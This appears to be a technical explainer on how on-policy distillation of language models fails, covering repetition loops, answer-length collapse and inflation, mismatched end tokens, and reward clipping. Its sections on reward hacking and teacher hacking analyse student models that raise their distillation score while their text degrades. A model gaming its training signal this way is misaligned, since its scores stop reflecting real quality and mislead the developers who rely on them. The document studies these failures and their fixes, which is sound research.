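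They tracked two measures. The truncation rate is the share of answers that reach the length limit before the model produces an end token. The repetition rate uses compression to detect repetition, since repetitive text compresses well. For each answer of more than 10,000 characters, the software compresses the last 10,000 with zlib, a standard compression program, and counts the answer as repetitive if that text shrinks by a factor of more than ten. Ordinary English prose shrinks by a factor of only about two or three, so the threshold picks out extreme repetition. The measure misses short answers that loop, and it can miss loops that begin shortly before the length limit.

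At first, accuracy on the MATH500 test problems improved gradually and the repetition rate was close to zero. The truncation rate on training rollouts was about 0.5 for the smaller student and 0.23 for the larger one, so many answers were already hitting the length limit without looping. Then, within about 30 steps, truncation rose towards 1 and repetition jumped to between 0.3 and 0.6. The same jump appeared on MATH500 at nearly the same step, and accuracy fell sharply. All three pairs showed this pattern.

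The gap between the two rates means a large share of the truncated answers did not meet the threshold for repetition. Some of these may contain milder or later loops, but answers can also run long for other reasons, such as the student having trouble producing an end token.

Around the jump, both models' average log probabilities for the student's tokens rose, as expected if repetition reinforces itself. The teacher's rose more than the student's, so the average token reward increased. This supports the worked example's assumption that the teacher is more confident than the student when copying. Luo and colleagues found that repetitive tokens had higher average rewards than other tokens throughout training, even early on, when they were very rare. After the collapse, repetitive tokens made up roughly 30% of all tokens, and their average reward was about 4 to 9 times that of other tokens.

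To explain how a rare pattern could take over so suddenly, Luo and colleagues split the update into two parts. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of prefixes inside repetitive stretches, and let $\Delta(c)$ be the average update at prefix $c$, which is the token reward multiplied by the gradient $s_t$ and averaged over the tokens the student might draw. The token-level gradient is then proportional to

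$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathbf{1}\{c \notin \mathcal{R}\}\,\Delta(c)\right] + \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathbf{1}\{c \in \mathcal{R}\}\,\Delta(c)\right],$$

where the prefixes come from the student's own rollouts and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The loop term depends on how often the student visits loop prefixes and on how strongly the update acts there. While loops are rare, the term is small even if the rewards inside them are high. As they become common, the term grows. If it also makes the student stay in loops longer, the next batch contains more loop prefixes and the process feeds itself.

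The formula holds for any division of the prefixes into two groups. The feedback is inferred from the token shares and average rewards, because Luo and colleagues did not measure the size or direction of the two gradient terms. If 30% of the tokens have 4 to 9 times the average reward of the rest, they account for roughly 63% to 79% of the total reward, but there are several reasons not to read this as their share of the update.

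One reason is that the average over loop tokens includes tokens that continue the repetition but generally excludes tokens that leave it. In the first row of the worked example, the average reward for tokens that repeat is +0.095, but the average over everything the student might draw at that prefix is −0.14. Loop tokens can therefore have a high average reward even when the average over all possible next tokens at the same prefixes is low.

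The factor of 4 to 9 is also hard to reconcile with the definition of the reward. As a comparison of favourable rewards, it makes sense only if loop tokens and other tokens both have positive average rewards. But the student's expected reward is zero or negative at every prefix, so the two averages should not both be positive if the tokens are exact samples from the student. The rollouts may not have been exact samples, or the recorded probabilities may have been inaccurate. The finding that loop tokens scored higher is more reliable than the exact multiple.

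A high reward may also change a token's probability very little. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a small update at a single prefix, the probability $p$ of a sampled token changes by at most the learning rate times the size of the reward times $2p(1-p)^2$. The factor $2p(1-p)^2$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.0002 at $p = 0.99$. If the student already gives a repeated token a probability close to 1, that probability will barely change, whatever the reward.

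Even the direction of the change is uncertain in a real network, where all positions share the same parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that a token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its reward when they updated the student on that position alone, but only about half the time when they updated it on many positions together, as training does. Loop prefixes resemble one another, so their updates may reinforce each other more than most, but none of these experiments tested this.

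The measurements by Luo and colleagues also seem to conflict with the near-perfect agreement between teacher and student that Yu and colleagues found inside loops, because rewards should be tiny where the two models' predictions are almost identical. The two findings may describe different stages of a loop. The teacher could give the repeated text a much higher probability than the student does during the first few copies, when the push towards repeating is strongest, and both models could be almost certain of it after sixteen copies. The experiments also used different models, so this explanation is only a hypothesis.

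### Is the copying tendency enough to cause a collapse?

Self-reinforcing repetition explains why a loop continues and why the teacher does little to stop it, but not why the student starts looping more often during training. On a fixed set of problems, Yu and colleagues found loops in 16.8% of rollouts before distillation and 48.4% afterwards. This comparison does not identify the cause of the increase.

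Zhang and colleagues found another cause of a similar collapse. Their student and teacher ended answers with different tokens, and correcting this mismatch removed the collapse. The models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B, the same pair Yu and colleagues used in their experiments with a strongly mismatched teacher, so the different end tokens may have contributed to the rise in looping there. The teacher put about 98.8% of its probability on tokens in both models' top 16 before the correction and 98.9% after it, so high agreement between the models did not distinguish a collapsing student from a healthy one. Luo and colleagues report no similar control for their three pairs. Their remedy, Stable-OPD, mixes in reference solutions and limits how far the student can drift from a reference model, so its success does not identify the cause either.

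*When Clipping Reverses Correction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most controlled evidence on the role of the loss. The experiments used self-distillation with Qwen3-4B and a forward KL loss. They included four pairs of runs, and the runs in each pair differed only in whether the loss was clipped, meaning that each token's contribution was capped at 0.05. Clipping is a common way to stop a few tokens from dominating the loss.

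An answer counted as ending in a loop if repeated text ran to its last token, with at least three complete copies and at least 30 tokens in total. In the unclipped runs, at most 2 of the 30 rollouts in any update ended this way. The clipped runs produced 25 to 450 times as many such endings as their unclipped counterparts. Both runs in each pair had the same teacher, so its tendency to copy cannot alone explain the difference.

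Huang and colleagues trace the repetition to the tokens that the student underestimates most. Normally, forward KL raises the probability of such a token. Once the token's contribution exceeds the cap, the part of the gradient that would raise its logit vanishes, and the remaining part lowers it. If the token would end a repetition, training makes the student less likely to choose it. Consistent with this explanation, the clipped students gave less probability to leaving a repetition than their teachers did, while the unclipped students stayed close to their teachers.

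This experiment uses a different loss and choice of teacher from ordinary on-policy distillation, and each setting had only one run, but it supports the view that a loop grows when training lowers the student's chance of leaving it. Clipping lowered that chance below the teacher's in the experiment, and a more confident teacher lowers it without clipping in the worked example. The experiment's unclipped students started as copies of their teachers, so they probably had little extra confidence in copying to learn. They rarely looped, even though they matched their teachers closely inside repetitions.

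## Why do some students stop almost at once and others never stop?

Repetition loops make answers run to the length limit, but on-policy distillation can distort answer length in other ways. The student's answers can shrink until they are very short or empty (length collapse), or grow until the limit cuts most of them off (length inflation). Several causes lie in how the software adds up rewards or marks the end of an answer, so they would affect a student even if its teacher judged unfamiliar text perfectly.

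### Adding up rewards favours short answers

The expected reward per token is zero when the student matches the teacher and negative otherwise. A sequence-level objective sums these rewards, so a longer answer gets a lower total even if the student matches the teacher equally well per token. At an average of −0.2 per token, a 5-token answer totals −1 and a 500-token answer totals −100.

Stopping too early also lowers the student's score, because a good teacher gives the end token a low probability there, but this penalty applies only once per answer. Suppose the teacher gives an empty answer a probability of one in a million. A student that always wrote nothing would score log 0.000001, or −13.8, while a 500-token answer at −0.2 per token would score −100. At that rate, any answer longer than about 69 tokens scores worse than an empty one. For a 500-token answer to score better, the student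 would have to average above −0.028 per token, which a small model may be unable to do.

Gu and colleagues met this problem with MiniLLM, whose update counts later rewards. They found that the sum favoured short text and led the student to output empty responses. Their remedy, length normalisation, replaces the sum of the rewards after token $t$ with

$$\frac{1}{T-t-1}\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

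The sum has $T-t$ terms, so the formula is close to a plain average except near the end of the answer. It leaves out the reward for token $t$ itself because MiniLLM computes that part of the gradient separately. With averaging, the 5-token and 500-token answers both score about −0.2.

Gu and colleagues tested length normalisation by removing it from MiniLLM while distilling a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 teacher into a 125-million-parameter student. They scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order. The validation score fell from 27.4 to 17.4 and the test score from 24.6 to 14.7. Removing either of MiniLLM's other two stabilising techniques lowered the scores less. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they may understate how bad the student eventually became.

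Most current systems use a token-level objective, which has no such sum, so MiniLLM's explanation for empty answers does not directly apply to them.

### When the two models end answers with different tokens

A base model, trained only to predict text, usually ends a document with an end-of-text token. A post-trained model, which has been trained further to act as an assistant, usually ends a reply with a separate end-of-message token. If a base student learns from a post-trained teacher, both may give stopping a high probability but assign that probability to different tokens.

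The table shows a made-up example at the end of a finished answer. The last column is the average push on each logit, calculated as in the full-vocabulary update.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Token reward | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's end token | 0.8 | 0.001 | −6.7 | −0.84 |
| Teacher's end token | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.95 | +25.3 | +3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Any other token | 0.2 | 0.049 | −1.4 | +0.84 |

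Both models would probably stop at this prefix, but they use different end tokens, and the update makes the student more likely to continue. The teacher's end token has a very large reward, but the student almost never samples it, so training compares only the student's own end token with the tokens that continue the answer. If training ran to completion at this prefix, the student would stop about 2% of the time, compared with about 95% for the teacher.

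Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (EOS stands for "end of sequence"). Their main experiment distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, with a limit of 7,168 tokens per answer. At the last position of each rollout, the student's probability for its own end token fell from about 0.8 early in training to nearly zero. Its probability for the teacher's preferred end token was about 10⁻¹¹ near the end of an answer. Answers grew longer throughout training, and many reached the limit. The student had often given the correct answer long before, then continued with redundant or repetitive text.

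They compared four fixes:

1. The software stops generation at either end token, but the distillation rewards stay the same.
2. The software adds up the teacher's probabilities for all end tokens and assigns the total to the student's own end token.
3. The software treats all end tokens as one stop action, and adds up their probabilities in both models before calculating the reward.
4. The software maps the teacher's probabilities as in the second fix, and also prevents the student from sampling any other end token.

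The first fix made almost no difference. Accepting another end token doesn't help if the student almost never writes it, and the rewards still penalise the one it does write. The other three fixes worked about equally well. They kept answer lengths much closer to the teacher's and prevented the student's stopping probability from collapsing. In the worked example, merging the tokens changes the reward for stopping from −6.7 to log(0.951/0.8), or +0.17.

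Yang and colleagues prefer merging because it does not require choosing a single correct end token. This matters for Gemma 3, whose base and post-trained versions list the same two end tokens in their settings but tend to use different ones, so comparing the settings alone would not reveal the mismatch. Merging substantially shortened answers in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 as well, although the Llama student still wrote much longer answers than its teacher.

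The effect on measured accuracy was smaller and varied between models. A student that writes the right answer and then fails to stop can still get full marks if the grading software finds the answer. One of the two graders in these experiments read only the last 300 characters of a response, so it was more sensitive to redundant text after the answer.

### What the end-token fix leaves unexplained

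Even with merged end tokens, answers first grew and then shortened in the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma runs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the token-level objective contributes to this because it leaves out the pressure to stop that caused trouble in MiniLLM. Let $p$ be the student's probability of stopping at some prefix. Let $C$ be the average reverse KL over the rest of the answer, counting zero when the student stops. They prove that the sequence-level update pushes the end token's logit up by

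$$p\,C$$

more than the token-level update does. If the student stops with probability 0.1 and would otherwise write 50 more tokens at a cost of 0.2 each, then $C$ is 9 and the missing push is 0.9, slightly larger than the harmful push in the table above. The term shrinks to zero as the student approaches the teacher, which fits a temporary rise in length. But it shows only that the token-level update favours stopping less than the sequence-level update does, and they did not test whether it caused the growth.

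A longer experiment by Yang and colleagues points to another cause. They used the final version of K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model, as the teacher and released checkpoints from earlier in its training as students. The earliest student already gave some probability to the teacher's preferred end token, so ordinary distillation could reinforce that token, and the student adopted it. But later in the run, its probability of stopping with any end token fell towards zero, and nearly all answers reached the length limit. Merging the end tokens made this collapse more gradual but didn't prevent it.

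Students that started from later checkpoints remained stable, but their runs lasted 200 steps instead of 400. The Qwen3, Llama and Gemma runs also lasted 200 steps, so they may have ended too soon to show a late collapse. The late collapse that Luo and colleagues found, described earlier, occurred without the same mismatch in declared end tokens. The mismatch is a well-supported cause of length inflation in some model pairs, but it can't explain every case.

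### Can padding or cutting an answer improve its score?

Averaging removes the penalty on long answers, but length can still affect the score in another way. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a student can raise an answer's average token reward without reasoning better, and calls both length exploitation.

One is padding. Suppose the reasoning ends at token $T_0$ with a total reward of $A$, and the student then adds filler with an average reward of $f$ until the answer is $T$ tokens long. The average for the whole answer is

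$$\bar r = \frac{A}{T} + \frac{T-T_0}{T}\,f.$$

A student can raise its average reward per token by adding filler. If 500 tokens of faulty reasoning have a total reward of −100, their average is −0.2. Adding 4,500 tokens of filler with rewards near zero raises the average to about −0.02. Stopping early can also raise the average, because an opening that restates the problem may have better rewards than the reasoning after it.

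Both patterns appeared in training. In one run, Qwen3-1.7B learned from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, and its answers grew until they reached the length limit. Accuracy fell sharply because the truncated answers no longer contained a valid final result, yet the average token reward kept rising. In another run, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained with reinforcement learning. Late in training, the student wrote only extremely short answers, which also had high average rewards.

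These results show that the average token reward can rise while answers get worse. The formula is weaker evidence about why the lengths changed. In Wang and colleagues' training loss, each token is updated on its own reward, so a filler token with zero reward gets no update, even if it raises the answer's average. Similarly, an end token that comes too early should have a strongly negative reward if the teacher gives it a low probability. Filler can still do harm indirectly, because in an averaged loss it dilutes the penalties for faulty reasoning, just as loops do.

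Different end tokens don't obviously explain these runs either. In the padding run, both models were post-trained Qwen3 models, which are configured with the same end tokens. The truncation run paired a base student with a post-trained teacher, but a mismatch there would probably lengthen answers. It is unclear what triggered the change in length in either run.

### Limiting extreme rewards

Wang and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the influence of extreme token rewards. Advantage clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Log-scale compression replaces each reward $r$ with

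$$\operatorname{sign}(r)\,\log(1+|r|).$$

This formula barely changes small rewards but shrinks large ones, so −0.51 becomes −0.41 and −6.7 becomes −2.0. It also keeps rewards in order of size, whereas clipping makes all rewards beyond a limit equal.

The table gives the average accuracy of the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, across seven mathematics benchmarks. The student scored 4.5 before training and 22.4 after reinforcement learning without a teacher. Both teachers had been trained with reinforcement learning.

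| Teacher | Plain distillation | With clipping | With log-scale compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

Only two of the four gains exceed one point. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so the gains of 0.5 and 0.1 could easily be noise. With the larger teacher, clipping also produced shorter answers than plain distillation. Wang and colleagues suggest that this teacher's extreme rewards contained both useful information and bias, and that clipping removed more of the bias than compression did.

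In the end-token example, a lower limit of −1 would give stopping and continuing the same reward, −1, which would remove the average push against stopping. Log-scale compression would reduce that push from 0.84 to 0.19. Neither method would push the student toward stopping, whereas merging the end tokens does. Clipping also has to suit the loss. Huang and colleagues, whose clipped students fell into loops, capped each token's contribution to a forward KL loss, which had a different effect from capping the reward.

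### Teachers that write longer answers than the student can

A teacher may also give stopping a low probability because it normally writes long answers. In *SimpleOPD*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) distilled SU-01, a mathematics model that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens on a hard problem, into models with smaller length budgets. The longest training rollouts were about 32,000 tokens. The teacher's own answer could be three times as long, so a low probability of stopping at that point would accurately reflect how much it usually writes.

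Under plain distillation, the student Intern-S2-Preview improved modestly, but its answers became much longer, and more of them repeated themselves or reached the length limit. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did worse and lost accuracy. In one test, it solved a competition problem correctly, then wrote the same ten sentences of self-checking 972 times and stopped only at the 160,000-token limit. Long answers can therefore end in loops even when something else first made them longer.

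He and colleagues first removed the rewards for the tokens that end the reasoning and the reply. This delayed the problem, but truncation still rose sharply later in training. One possible reason is that the rewards for other tokens still affect stopping. Suppose the student has finished its answer and gives continuing a probability of 0.2, while the teacher gives it 0.9. Each token that continues the answer then gets a reward of log(0.9/0.2), or about +1.5. This reward makes continuing more likely and stopping less likely, even if the end token has no reward.

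Their second fix added a penalty for moving away from the student's original probabilities, which kept truncation close to zero. On ProofBench, a set of mathematical proof problems, Intern-S2-Preview scored 21.7 before distillation. After distillation, it scored 38.1 with only the special-token fix, 38.5 with only the penalty, and 44.5 with both, close to the teacher's 45.0. The comparison includes no score for plain distillation, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the fixes.

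The penalty needs tuning because it also holds back useful changes. GLM-4.7-Flash, as the student, scored 39.7 on ProofBench with a penalty weight of 1.0, 37.2 with 0.5 and 38.0 with 1.2. All three scores were well above the original 30.8.

### Forward KL often keeps answers shorter

The direction of the KL divergence also affects length. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base with all four combinations of KL direction (forward or reverse) and text source (student or teacher). The table gives average answer lengths in tokens after training with the 4-billion-parameter teacher on text of up to 4,096 tokens. The tests cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, and the benchmarks run roughly from easiest to hardest.

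| Who wrote the training text | Loss | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Forward KL | 582 | 2,031 | 4,109 | 5,049 |
| Student | Reverse KL | 8,166 | 8,189 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 4,807 | 6,257 | 7,004 | 7,575 |
| Teacher | Reverse KL | 7,286 | 7,951 | 8,079 | 8,192 |

Reverse KL produced answers close to the length limit even when the teacher had written all the training text. Unfamiliar text can't explain the long answers in that case, because the teacher scored only its own writing. Forward KL did not always keep answers short either. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and student-written text, its average answer lengths ranged from 3,095 to 8,152 tokens.

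Answer length also depended on how much of each student-written answer was used in training. When Zhao and colleagues trained with reverse KL on only the first 128 tokens, the student's GSM8K answers averaged 521 tokens, compared with 8,166 after training on up to 4,096. Few answers to such problems end within 128 tokens, so training on only those tokens probably had little effect on when the student stops.

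Zhao and colleagues link the inflation to a collapse in entropy, in which the student trained with reverse KL concentrated nearly all its probability on a few tokens. A mismatch between the teacher's and student's end tokens could produce the same pattern, because forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability. In the end-token example, forward KL pushes the logit of the teacher's end token up by 0.95, while reverse KL barely moves it. It is unclear whether the teachers in this study had a different end token from the student. The main text names Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but the appendix names the base versions, which declare the same end token as the student.

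Mixing forward and reverse KL kept answer length steady only when forward KL had most of the weight. Accuracy was then nearly as high as with pure reverse KL, and sometimes slightly higher. Answers were still long when the two losses had equal weight or reverse KL had more.

Another approach kept pure reverse KL but started with short rollouts and lengthened them only while the student's entropy stayed above a threshold. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, this shortened the average answer from 8,185 to 2,688 tokens and raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 40.0%.

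### Which causes would remain with a perfect teacher?

Most of the causes of overly short or long outputs could still operate even if the teacher gave sensible probabilities after any text, however strange. Such a teacher would give a high probability to leaving a loop, and to stopping once the student had finished its answer.

| Cause | Effect on length | Possible with a perfect teacher? |
|---|---|---|
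| The objective adds up later rewards while the student is still imperfect | Shorter | Yes |
| The token-level objective ignores the cost of continuing | Less pressure to stop | Yes |
| The models use different end tokens | Longer | Yes |
| Filler reduces the weight of penalties in an averaged loss | Weaker correction of long answers | Yes, if the student already writes filler |
| The teacher's normal answers exceed the student's length limit | Longer | Yes |
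| The teacher gives high probability to continuing a loop or needless text | Longer | No |

Only the last row depends on the teacher assigning misleading probabilities to unfamiliar text. Longer and longer answers are therefore weak evidence that a teacher is unreliable. With a base student and a post-trained teacher, the end tokens are the easiest thing to check.

The causes can also reinforce one another. A student that can't end a finished answer has to write something after it, and a teacher that normally stops there has rarely seen such text. The teacher may then assign higher probability to repetition, as in the loops described earlier. Yang and colleagues argue that failing to stop comes before the other proposed mechanisms for length inflation. This is plausible for answers that were already correct before the repetition began, but a loop can also start mid-reasoning. In another test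 by He and colleagues, the student got stuck on a calculation within its first thousand tokens and repeated a single token more than 34,000 times without reaching an answer.

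## Is the collapse reward hacking?

Reward hacking is raising a training score through behaviour the score was not meant to favour. In on-policy distillation, this would mean that the optimiser works as designed and the student's text gets higher scores from the teacher, but the text gets worse by an independent standard. In that case, a more effective optimiser would not help and might speed up the decline. If training is instead failing to bring the student close to the teacher, the term is misleading and the student needs a more effective optimiser.

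### Lower divergence, worse text

MiniLLM uses the length normalisation described earlier and samples its training text from a mixture of the student's and teacher's probabilities. When Gu and colleagues removed either measure, the reverse KL between student and teacher still fell during training, but the student soon wrote repeated, short or meaningless strings to which the teacher gave high probability. They called this reward hacking and saw it especially in small students. Without mixed sampling, the test score dropped from 24.6 to 20.4.

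The training loss fell while an outside measure of quality ended well below the full method's, so both parts of the claim appear here. But the experiment doesn't show whether the teacher's scores already favoured bad text before training, or what the student would have done with more capacity.

### One healthy run and one collapsed run

Cui and colleagues compared two runs of sampled-token distillation with token-level updates. In the healthy run, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned from JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning. In the other, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pair that earlier work had found to collapse. Each run had 100 rounds of 256 student answers. The table gives results on the AIME competition problems from 2024 to 2026.

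| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Truncated | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

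The first student became much like its teacher. The second learned to keep writing until it reached the length limit, which its teacher rarely does. The second student's accuracy rose from almost nothing, so the decline in quality is in the length and repetition of its answers. Repetition is only part of the problem, since at least 61% of its answers were truncated without being severely repetitive.

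The runs differed in student, teacher, training problems and length limit, so this is not a controlled comparison. Cui and colleagues saw a similar failure when they replaced the Qwen3-4B teacher with Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the problem is not specific to one teacher. However, the student was the same base model each time.

Their first evidence that optimisation worked normally is that the loss and the average token reward levelled off smoothly in both runs. The initial students also gave high probability to the answers that the trained students wrote, so training had selected behaviour already available. Answers to the same problem became more alike, mildly in the healthy run and sharply in the collapsed one. These observations rule out a diverging loss, but they are weaker evidence that training reached a good solution, because a student stuck in a loop also produces small, stable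 rewards.

### What did the teacher's scores favour before training?

Cui and colleagues tested whether the teacher's scores favoured bad answers before training began. They extended the earlier ranking of the untrained student's answers to both teacher-student pairs, ordering the answers by average token reward and dividing them into ten equal groups. With the JustRL teacher, groups with higher rewards contained more correct answers, and their lengths were closer to the teacher's average. With the Qwen3-4B teacher, answers in the higher-reward groups were longer, more repetitive and more often truncated, while accuracy stayed close to zero across the groups.

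The accuracy figures for the Qwen3-4B teacher are not very informative because only 0.2% of the student's answers were correct. Even with a perfect ranking, only 2% of the answers in the top group would have been correct. The trend in length and repetition is more informative, and it matches what happened during training.

However, a ranking by average reward does not show what the update will reinforce. Most token rewards are negative, and Cui and colleagues argue that training suppresses tokens less when their rewards are less negative, so these tokens become more likely relative to the rest. This holds for tokens that compete at the same prefix. An answer that repeats itself for 8,000 tokens at rewards near zero improves its average reward, but a token-level update does not credit the token that led into the loop for that improvement.

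To connect the ranking to training, Cui and colleagues measured what they call the selection gap. They took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of a fixed set of answers from before training. For each answer, they calculated the change in its negative log-likelihood (NLL) under the student, where an increase means that the answer has become less likely. The selection gap is

$$\Gamma = \overline{\Delta \mathrm{NLL}}_{\text{lowest tenth}} - \overline{\Delta \mathrm{NLL}}_{\text{highest tenth}}.$$

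A positive gap means training has moved the student towards answers the teacher scores highly, relative to those it scores poorly. The gap rose from near zero to 0.07 in the healthy run and to about 26 in the collapsed one. The collapsed student's probabilities had therefore moved strongly in the direction of the teacher's ranking, rather than drifting at random.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because it can grow when low-scoring answers become much less likely, even if high-scoring ones do not become more likely. A student that can no longer stop generating gives low probability to any finished answer. If finished answers were concentrated in the lowest-scoring group, this alone would widen the gap.

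### If the teacher rarely loops, what is there to exploit?

Reverse KL between two distributions over whole answers is zero only when the distributions are identical, so a student at the exact optimum would write like the teacher, with 2.1% of its answers truncated and none severely repetitive. In the usual examples of reward hacking, the highest-scoring behaviour is bad, whereas here it is to copy a competent teacher. This suggests that the collapsed student has not been optimised well enough.

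The objection also applies to token-level training. Every rollout starts from the prompt, so a student that matched the teacher's token probabilities at every prefix it reached would produce each full response with the same probability as the teacher, and would loop just as rarely. A student that loops far more often must disagree with its teacher at some of the prefixes it visits.

That disagreement can be very small on average, though. Let $a$ be the share of the teacher's answers that are truncated and $b$ the share of the student's. Sorting answers into truncated and finished can hide differences between the models but cannot create any, so the reverse KL over whole answers is at least

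$$b\log\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a}.$$

With $a = 0.021$ and $b = 0.994$, the minimum is about 3.8, or less than 0.0005 per token over an average of 8,160 tokens. The actual loss may have been much higher, but the average loss can be very close to zero even when almost every answer runs to the limit. The objection is right that exact matching leaves nothing to exploit, but there can still be a great deal to exploit when the match is slightly imperfect.

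What could keep a student from closing the remaining gap? Token-level updates are one candidate, because they ignore the cost of moving towards bad prefixes. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, measured how much this omission matters. They split the gradient of the average loss into a part $g$, which token-level training follows, and a part $h$, which reflects changes in the prefixes the student visits. In an idealised model with very small steps, the loss $L$ changes at the rate

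$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\lVert g\rVert^2\,(1+\alpha), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\langle h, g\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

If $1+\alpha$ is negative, the shift in prefixes outweighs the improvement at each prefix, and the loss rises. The estimate of $1+\alpha$ was positive at 19 of 20 checkpoints in a coding run with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, but at only 12 and 13 of 20 in two mathematics runs. The omission may therefore slow learning in some settings, but it was not a consistent obstacle.

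These runs stalled rather than collapsing into repetition. The loss in the formula is averaged over positions, so drifting into loops, where the two models agree, would lower it, and the drift could register as an improvement in $h$. Degenerate text can also arise without the token-level update. MiniLLM's update includes later rewards, and its students still produced degenerate strings when Gu and colleagues removed the safeguards.

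Limited student capacity is a second candidate, and it can make bad text optimal even under the sequence-level objective. Suppose a student always writes the same loop. The teacher gives the loop's opening a total log probability of −30, then gives each of the remaining 7,000 tokens before the length limit a probability of 0.999. The student has zero entropy, so its reverse KL is about 30 + 7 = 37. A student that writes sensible 500-token answers but differs from the teacher by 0.2 per token has a reverse KL of 100. An exact copy of the teacher would have a lower reverse KL than either, but if the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly, the loop scores better than the sensible answers. This fits the observation that hacking was worse in MiniLLM's smaller students.

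Limited capacity is a poor explanation for the collapse that Cui and colleagues studied, because a 1.7-billion-parameter student with the same teacher did not collapse when it started from a fine-tuned checkpoint.

That result suggests limited exploration, since a student barely learns tokens it almost never samples. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this by repeatedly applying sampled-token updates to a simple probability distribution instead of a network. When the student began far from the teacher, its most likely token gradually lost probability to other tokens, while the probability of the teacher's most likely token stayed near zero.

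The collapse can fairly be called reward hacking if the term means that training follows a score into behaviour nobody wanted, but not if it implies that the teacher's scores are highest for a student that loops. In the run that Cui and colleagues studied, the student probably had the capacity to do better but no effective way to get there from its starting point.

### Teacher hacking

Teacher hacking is a related term with a stricter definition. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses it for cases where the distance between student and teacher decreases during training while the distance between the student and the true target increases. The true target is the behaviour developers want. The teacher only approximates that behaviour, so a student can move away from it by copying the teacher's errors.

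Normally, nobody can calculate the distance to the true target, so the experiment used a third language model, the oracle, as the ground truth. The teacher learned from the oracle, and the student learned from the teacher, using prompts from real datasets. Throughout training, the experiment measured both the proxy metric, which is the distance from student to teacher, and the golden metric, which is the distance from student to oracle.

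Tiapkin and colleagues found teacher hacking when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of teacher-written answers. The proxy metric first fell according to a power law, and hacking emerged when training departed from it. Hacking did not occur with fresh answers sampled during training from either the teacher or the student. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the diversity of the data. Using more varied prompts or a larger fixed dataset also reduced hacking.

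This is compatible with the collapse, even though the collapse happened on fresh text from the student, because the two works define and measure different failures. Tiapkin and colleagues measured distance from a known target, while Cui and colleagues measured truncation, repetition and the teacher's preferences among existing answers. The collapsed student may not meet the first condition for teacher hacking. Its truncation rate rose from 4.1% to 99.4%, away from the teacher's 2.1%, and nobody reported its total distance from the teacher over whole answers.

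Diversity may connect the two results. Sampling new answers in every round normally supplies varied data, but not if the student's answers have become nearly identical, as they did in the collapsed run. No experiment has tested this explanation.

Teacher hacking can also occur without degenerate text. If a student starts closer to the true target than its teacher is, successful imitation will make it worse. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) showed this in practice in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, where they distilled JustRL-1.5B from its own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. The student's performance fell almost exactly to its earlier level. It would be odd to call this exploitation, since the student learned to imitate its teacher as intended.

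### Could different end tokens account for the collapse?

The strongest rival explanation for the collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base is the end-token mismatch described earlier, which Yang and colleagues observed in the same pair of models that Cui and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues corrected the mismatch for the Qwen3-8B teacher, with which Cui and colleagues also saw the failure. Matching the end tokens reduced the share of rollouts that reached the length limit from 95% to 25% and shortened the average validation answer from 7,234 to 3,939 tokens.

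Zhang and colleagues also left the mismatch in place but removed the gradient wherever the student sampled an end token. Again only 25% of rollouts reached the limit. This change does not help the teacher recognise loops or alter its scores for repeated text. So in this pair, the teacher's tendency to continue loops was not enough to cause the collapse within 200 steps without the penalty on stopping to trigger it.

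A severe penalty on a token other than the end token does not have the same effect. In five further runs, Zhang and colleagues matched the end tokens and then set the teacher's log probability for one common token, such as "The", "So" or a heading mark, to −10 whenever the student sampled it. Each time, the student stopped using the penalised token, and accuracy fell only slightly. Unlike the token that ends an answer, a token such as "The" can be replaced by other words.

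Cui and colleagues report no control for end tokens, and the mismatch between the student's and teacher's end tokens could also affect their ranking. Zhang and colleagues recorded a reward of −22.5 for the end token of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a different teacher that used another end token. If the average includes such a token, it lowers the average reward of a finished 200-token answer by 0.11, but that of a 2,000-token answer by only 0.01. Truncated answers have no end token, so the penalty doesn't apply to them. The ranking would then favour long and truncated answers even if the teacher judged the rest of the text accurately.

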